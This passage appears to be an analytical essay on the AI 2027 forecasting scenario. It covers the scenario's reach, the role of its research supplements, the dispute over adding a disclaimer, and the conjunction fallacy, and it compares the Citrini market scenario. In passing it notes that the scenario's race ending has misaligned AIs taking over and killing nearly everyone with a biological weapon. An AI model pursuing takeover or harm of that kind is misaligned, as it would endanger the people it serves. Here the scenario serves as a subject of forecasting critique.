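The new model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the old model had predicted. A major reason was that the team now expected a smaller speedup from AI before that point, the kind of speedup the story puts at 50 percent. The team has kept revising the model since. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author weighted three ways of estimating when coding will be fully automated, and the model combines them into an overall forecast.

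Plan A, the team's next scenario, came out in July 2026. It describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction." According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the authors repeat this on the scenario's front page, add that it is not their best guess about the future, and describe their disagreements over timelines. They also give their medians from when they finished AI 2027, which were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 to 2035 for the others. AI 2027's introduction had nothing about medians at first.

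In a supplement that compares the plans, five authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 percent and the chance of a near-full-speed race at 25 to 50 percent. The About page has a changelog, so readers no longer have to find each correction where it was made. Hamamoto found the changelog recording corrections as late as September.

As before, the site puts a long story first and the arguments in separate documents. There are now more than a dozen of these supplements, and Scott Alexander ended Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by telling readers not to miss them, "hidden in the top right corner." In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader pointed out that footnote 99 had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" when the authors presumably meant 200 times.

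## Reach, readers' trust and the case against the format

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 site within a few weeks of its release in April 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later reached many more people by retelling the scenario in a video on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. It expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. Viewers had spent 1.4 million hours on it, a little over nine minutes per view, or just under a third of the video's length. There are no comparable figures for the website, so it's unclear how much of the story visitors read. The authors also don't seem to have published how many people opened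 a box or a supplement.

### How much of this the format explains

The site had a lot of help that did not depend on how its web page works. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova discussed the scenario on their own podcast. Alexander brought the readers of his blog, and Lifland told AXRP that Alexander's rewriting of the drafts was probably a very large part of the success.

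The videos give a rough idea of how the story does without the site, because they drop the dashboard, the footnotes and the boxes. 80,000 Hours thinks the topic was probably a major factor, since AI 2027 "seems to do well by default." A BBC World Service video about it did unusually well for that channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did 8.1 times as well as her average. The next AI in Context video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had the same presenter and a similar budget, and it got 2.7 million views. So good production could draw millions of views for a different subject, but AI 2027 drew about three times as many. The site may still deserve some credit for the videos if their makers heard of the scenario through it.

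People noticed the dashboard. Someone made a clip of an anime girl dancing in front of it, and a San Francisco bar played the clip at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour."

A scenario from the following year spread at least as fast with a much simpler format. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called it a "self-published work of fiction." The scenario is about 7,000 words long and is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In it, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less, so companies earn less and replace more workers.

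Millions of people viewed the scenario within days. It came out on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent the next day, with losses concentrated in the sectors the scenario describes, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026). Semafor adds that uncertainty about tariffs also played a part. Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that three software companies named in the scenario each lost more than 9 percent and that IBM lost 13 percent.

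Citrini did this without a purpose-built website, a moving dashboard or five research supplements. But it had the advantage of being about its readers' own money, at a time when investors had already been through several waves of selling over AI. The comparison shows that a story about AI with dates attached can spread widely as an ordinary blog post, but not how many readers AI 2027 would have lost in that format.

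### What readers trusted

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI 2027's readers about how much they believed it, or to have shown people the same scenario with and without the dashboard and supplements. 80,000 Hours has detailed viewing figures for its video but no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. The rest of the evidence is people's impressions.

titotal, the physicist who found the errors in the superhuman coder graph, suspected that the "secret sauce" was a compelling story combined with research that looked rigorous. Alexander had a different impression. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that many people seemed to have missed the existence of the supplements, which he thought turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate.

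If Alexander was right, the supplements can't have impressed those readers directly. But titotal could still be right about the overall effect, because the dashboard and charts are hard to miss, and hearing about the research can reassure people who never open it. Kokotajlo announced the scenario as "deeply researched," and Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others sometimes cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take the story seriously.

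One author wrote that the team sent the timelines supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but that almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did study it, but the team mainly wanted their estimates of the model's inputs and didn't specifically ask about its structure. No reviewer raised the problems that titotal later found. The long list of reviewers on the site is therefore better evidence for the quality of the scenario than for the date in its title.

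Clear labels don't always help either. When the team launched its later forecasting model, the front page showed results based on Lifland's estimates, labeled as his in the text beside the graphs, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that it was better to display Kokotajlo's numbers, since he was more prominent. Lifland also thought the title AI 2027 had made people focus on the date more than the authors expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

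titotal's biggest worry was that people were making life decisions because of a weak model, which he said he had seen happen. A forum writer who works on AI governance looked for examples and defended what they found. Saving less for a few years or putting off having children seemed to the writer a reasonable hedge for anyone who thinks AI might transform the world in their lifetime. Carrying on as before is also a bet, and the writer thought far more people were making that one. The two disagree about which mistake would cost more. Neither had figures for how many people had changed their plans.

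### What the supplements were for

Some readers who knew about the supplements misunderstood their purpose. A commenter in the discussion of titotal's critique wrote that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story "in any meaningful sense." These people had apparently assumed that the authors built a model, ran it, then wrote a story about the results.

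Habryka, who helped build the site, had never seen the supplements that way. He called most of them helpful essays about some of the intuitions behind the scenario. He compared the timelines supplement to the quick calculation a blogger might do mid-post to make sure an idea isn't completely crazy. He wanted people to argue with the story and its expandable boxes, and he wondered whether the site would be better without supplements.

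Kokotajlo thought Habryka was closer to the truth than the commenter but was still underselling the supplements. After comparing memories with Lifland, he described what each one had contributed:

| Supplement | What it contributed, according to Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- |
| Compute | The authors copied its results directly into the story, starting with a version from early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions led the authors to choose the goals that the AIs have in the story |
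| Security | It confirmed that a theft of the weights was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It helped the authors choose milestones and AI R&D progress multipliers, but they mostly used it as a check |
| Timelines | It served mostly as a check on a date the authors had already picked |

The date came from Kokotajlo's median when the project began. He had based it on arguments about training AIs to act on their own over long tasks, and on a "very crude, handwavy version" of what later became one of the supplement's two models. Lifland gave AXRP a similar account in 2026, adding that the compute figures were much easier to change late in the process than the date.

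The two supplements that defend the most disputed parts of the forecast served mainly as checks on it. Kokotajlo wrote that if the timelines model had persuaded the authors that 2027 was implausible, they would have rewritten the story. But titotal gave a reason to doubt that the model could have persuaded them. He drew six curves on METR's time-horizon graph, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring the measurements that didn't fit. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrived in less than a year, in ten years or never, so someone with that much freedom can find a curve for almost any date they already believe in.

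The modeling changed some minds. It was a significant reason Kokotajlo's median shifted by one year before publication, though readers of the story couldn't see this effect.

One AI 2027 author estimated that the timelines model took about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, and was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned the model. A commenter suggested that a model made with less effort probably has more mistakes to find, and that the early date was the project's most newsworthy claim, whereas AI researchers had been discussing takeoffs as fast as the scenario's for years. The second explanation seems especially strong because the project has a year in its name.

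### The argument over a disclaimer

Lifland agreed that the timelines supplement had no prominent statement of how much it relied on the authors' judgment, and he was torn about adding a warning. He could see that people might get the wrong impression. Other people's forecasts had frustrated him for the same reason, so he thought he might be a hypocrite.

However, he feared that the warning would lead readers outside the rationalist community, the online circle around LessWrong, to dismiss the forecast as useless, when he considered it pretty informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. He had also assumed everyone knew that such forecasts depend on intuition, and he thought the three sets of results at the top of the supplement partly showed this.

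A reader who had found the marketing "kind of misleading" replied that leaving out the warning invited critiques like titotal's, which could damage the project's credibility more than the warning would. That is a good tactical argument, but the more basic one is that readers need to know how the authors made a forecast to decide how much weight to give it. If an accurate description makes them trust it less, some of their earlier trust was a mistake. The authors added a disclaimer about six months after this exchange.

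### Persuasion by story

Another commenter called gripping storytelling a "symmetric weapon," meaning that it persuades people equally well of true and false claims. Some people had complained that titotal's title, which called the timelines model "bad," attacked the project's status. The commenter thought that anyone who objected to the title for that reason should be equally suspicious of a dramatic story with a big publicity campaign, but wasn't condemning AI 2027.

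Habryka, who admitted he was biased, replied that hardly any other media this accessible had tried as hard to be compelling only if its claims were true. He cited the many rounds of comments on the drafts. Those comments probably removed many errors, but they don't answer the objection, because revision can make a story both more gripping and more accurate, and readers can't tell how much of its effect on them comes from its accuracy.

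The Citrini scenario is a useful test of disclaimers because the stocks fell even though its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction." Later that week the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal arguing that the scenario showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners even though the program occasionally reminded them that it was a drama. Both cases are imperfect comparisons, because historians have argued that newspapers exaggerated the panic of 1938, and traders sometimes sell a stock only because they expect others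 to.

AI 2027 was meant to have some of this effect. Co-author Lifland told AXRP that people find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. That is a benefit if the forecast is roughly right, but it also spreads the error if the forecast is wrong.

AI 2027 has protections that most stories lack, including dated predictions, published code and rewards for finding mistakes, but they work slowly. titotal had planned to ignore the project and wait for its predictions to fail, and he examined the code only because the story kept spreading. His critique appeared more than two months after the release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was how review should work, with a public claim attracting a capable critic, and he rejected the economist Tyler Cowen's view that such forecasts need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz may be right that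 a journal would have done no better, but a large part of the audience had read the story before the critique appeared.

The website's protections also disappear when the story is retold elsewhere. A skeptical reader of the website can at least click through to the supporting arguments. 80,000 Hours mentions a critique by Matt Reardon, whose main complaint was that its AI 2027 video didn't make an argument.

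### The price of detail

The probability of a detailed scenario falls quickly as it gets longer. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Yet detail often makes a story feel more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read a description of an outspoken woman named Linda, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

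Lifland answered on AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as one that detailed could be. For the big questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how involved the government becomes, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They knew many of the smaller details were individually improbable.

By this reasoning, readers should ask how likely something broadly similar is. If only three of the ten steps matter, the chance rises from 11 percent to about 51 percent (0.8^3). But readers then need to know which steps matter and how sure the authors are of each, and the story seldom includes this. In the race ending, for example, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030, which may be the story's most memorable event. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans, if they took over, at less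 than 50 percent, and that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. They didn't feel strongly about the exact year either.

The second ending helps a little. Lifland said the authors included it partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

Another problem with choosing the most likely event at each step is that nothing surprising ever happens. Lifland gave the example of a bizarre event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the more likely option will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63 percent. He thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but he knew that critics would have singled out each one.

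Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He connected this to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take because their plan leaves out what could go wrong. He also argued that surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up. If so, leaving them out makes the scenario's timeline too fast.

The AI Futures Project largely accepted this point when a reader named Yitzi wrote a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, a story made of likely events would include none of them, but the chance of at least one happening is about 66 percent. The project gave this as part of the reason its median was later than its mode.

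The project hoped that the scenario's detail would prompt equally specific disagreement, and to some extent it did. Jan Kulveit bet the project that the new scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. He will pay $800 if he loses and receive $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least about 89 percent sure of winning. The project complained in a blog post that it was "basically giving money away" to him. But most of the other bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and the project began asking for bets on what would happen if there were one. Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on the scenario, especially given how much attention it had received.
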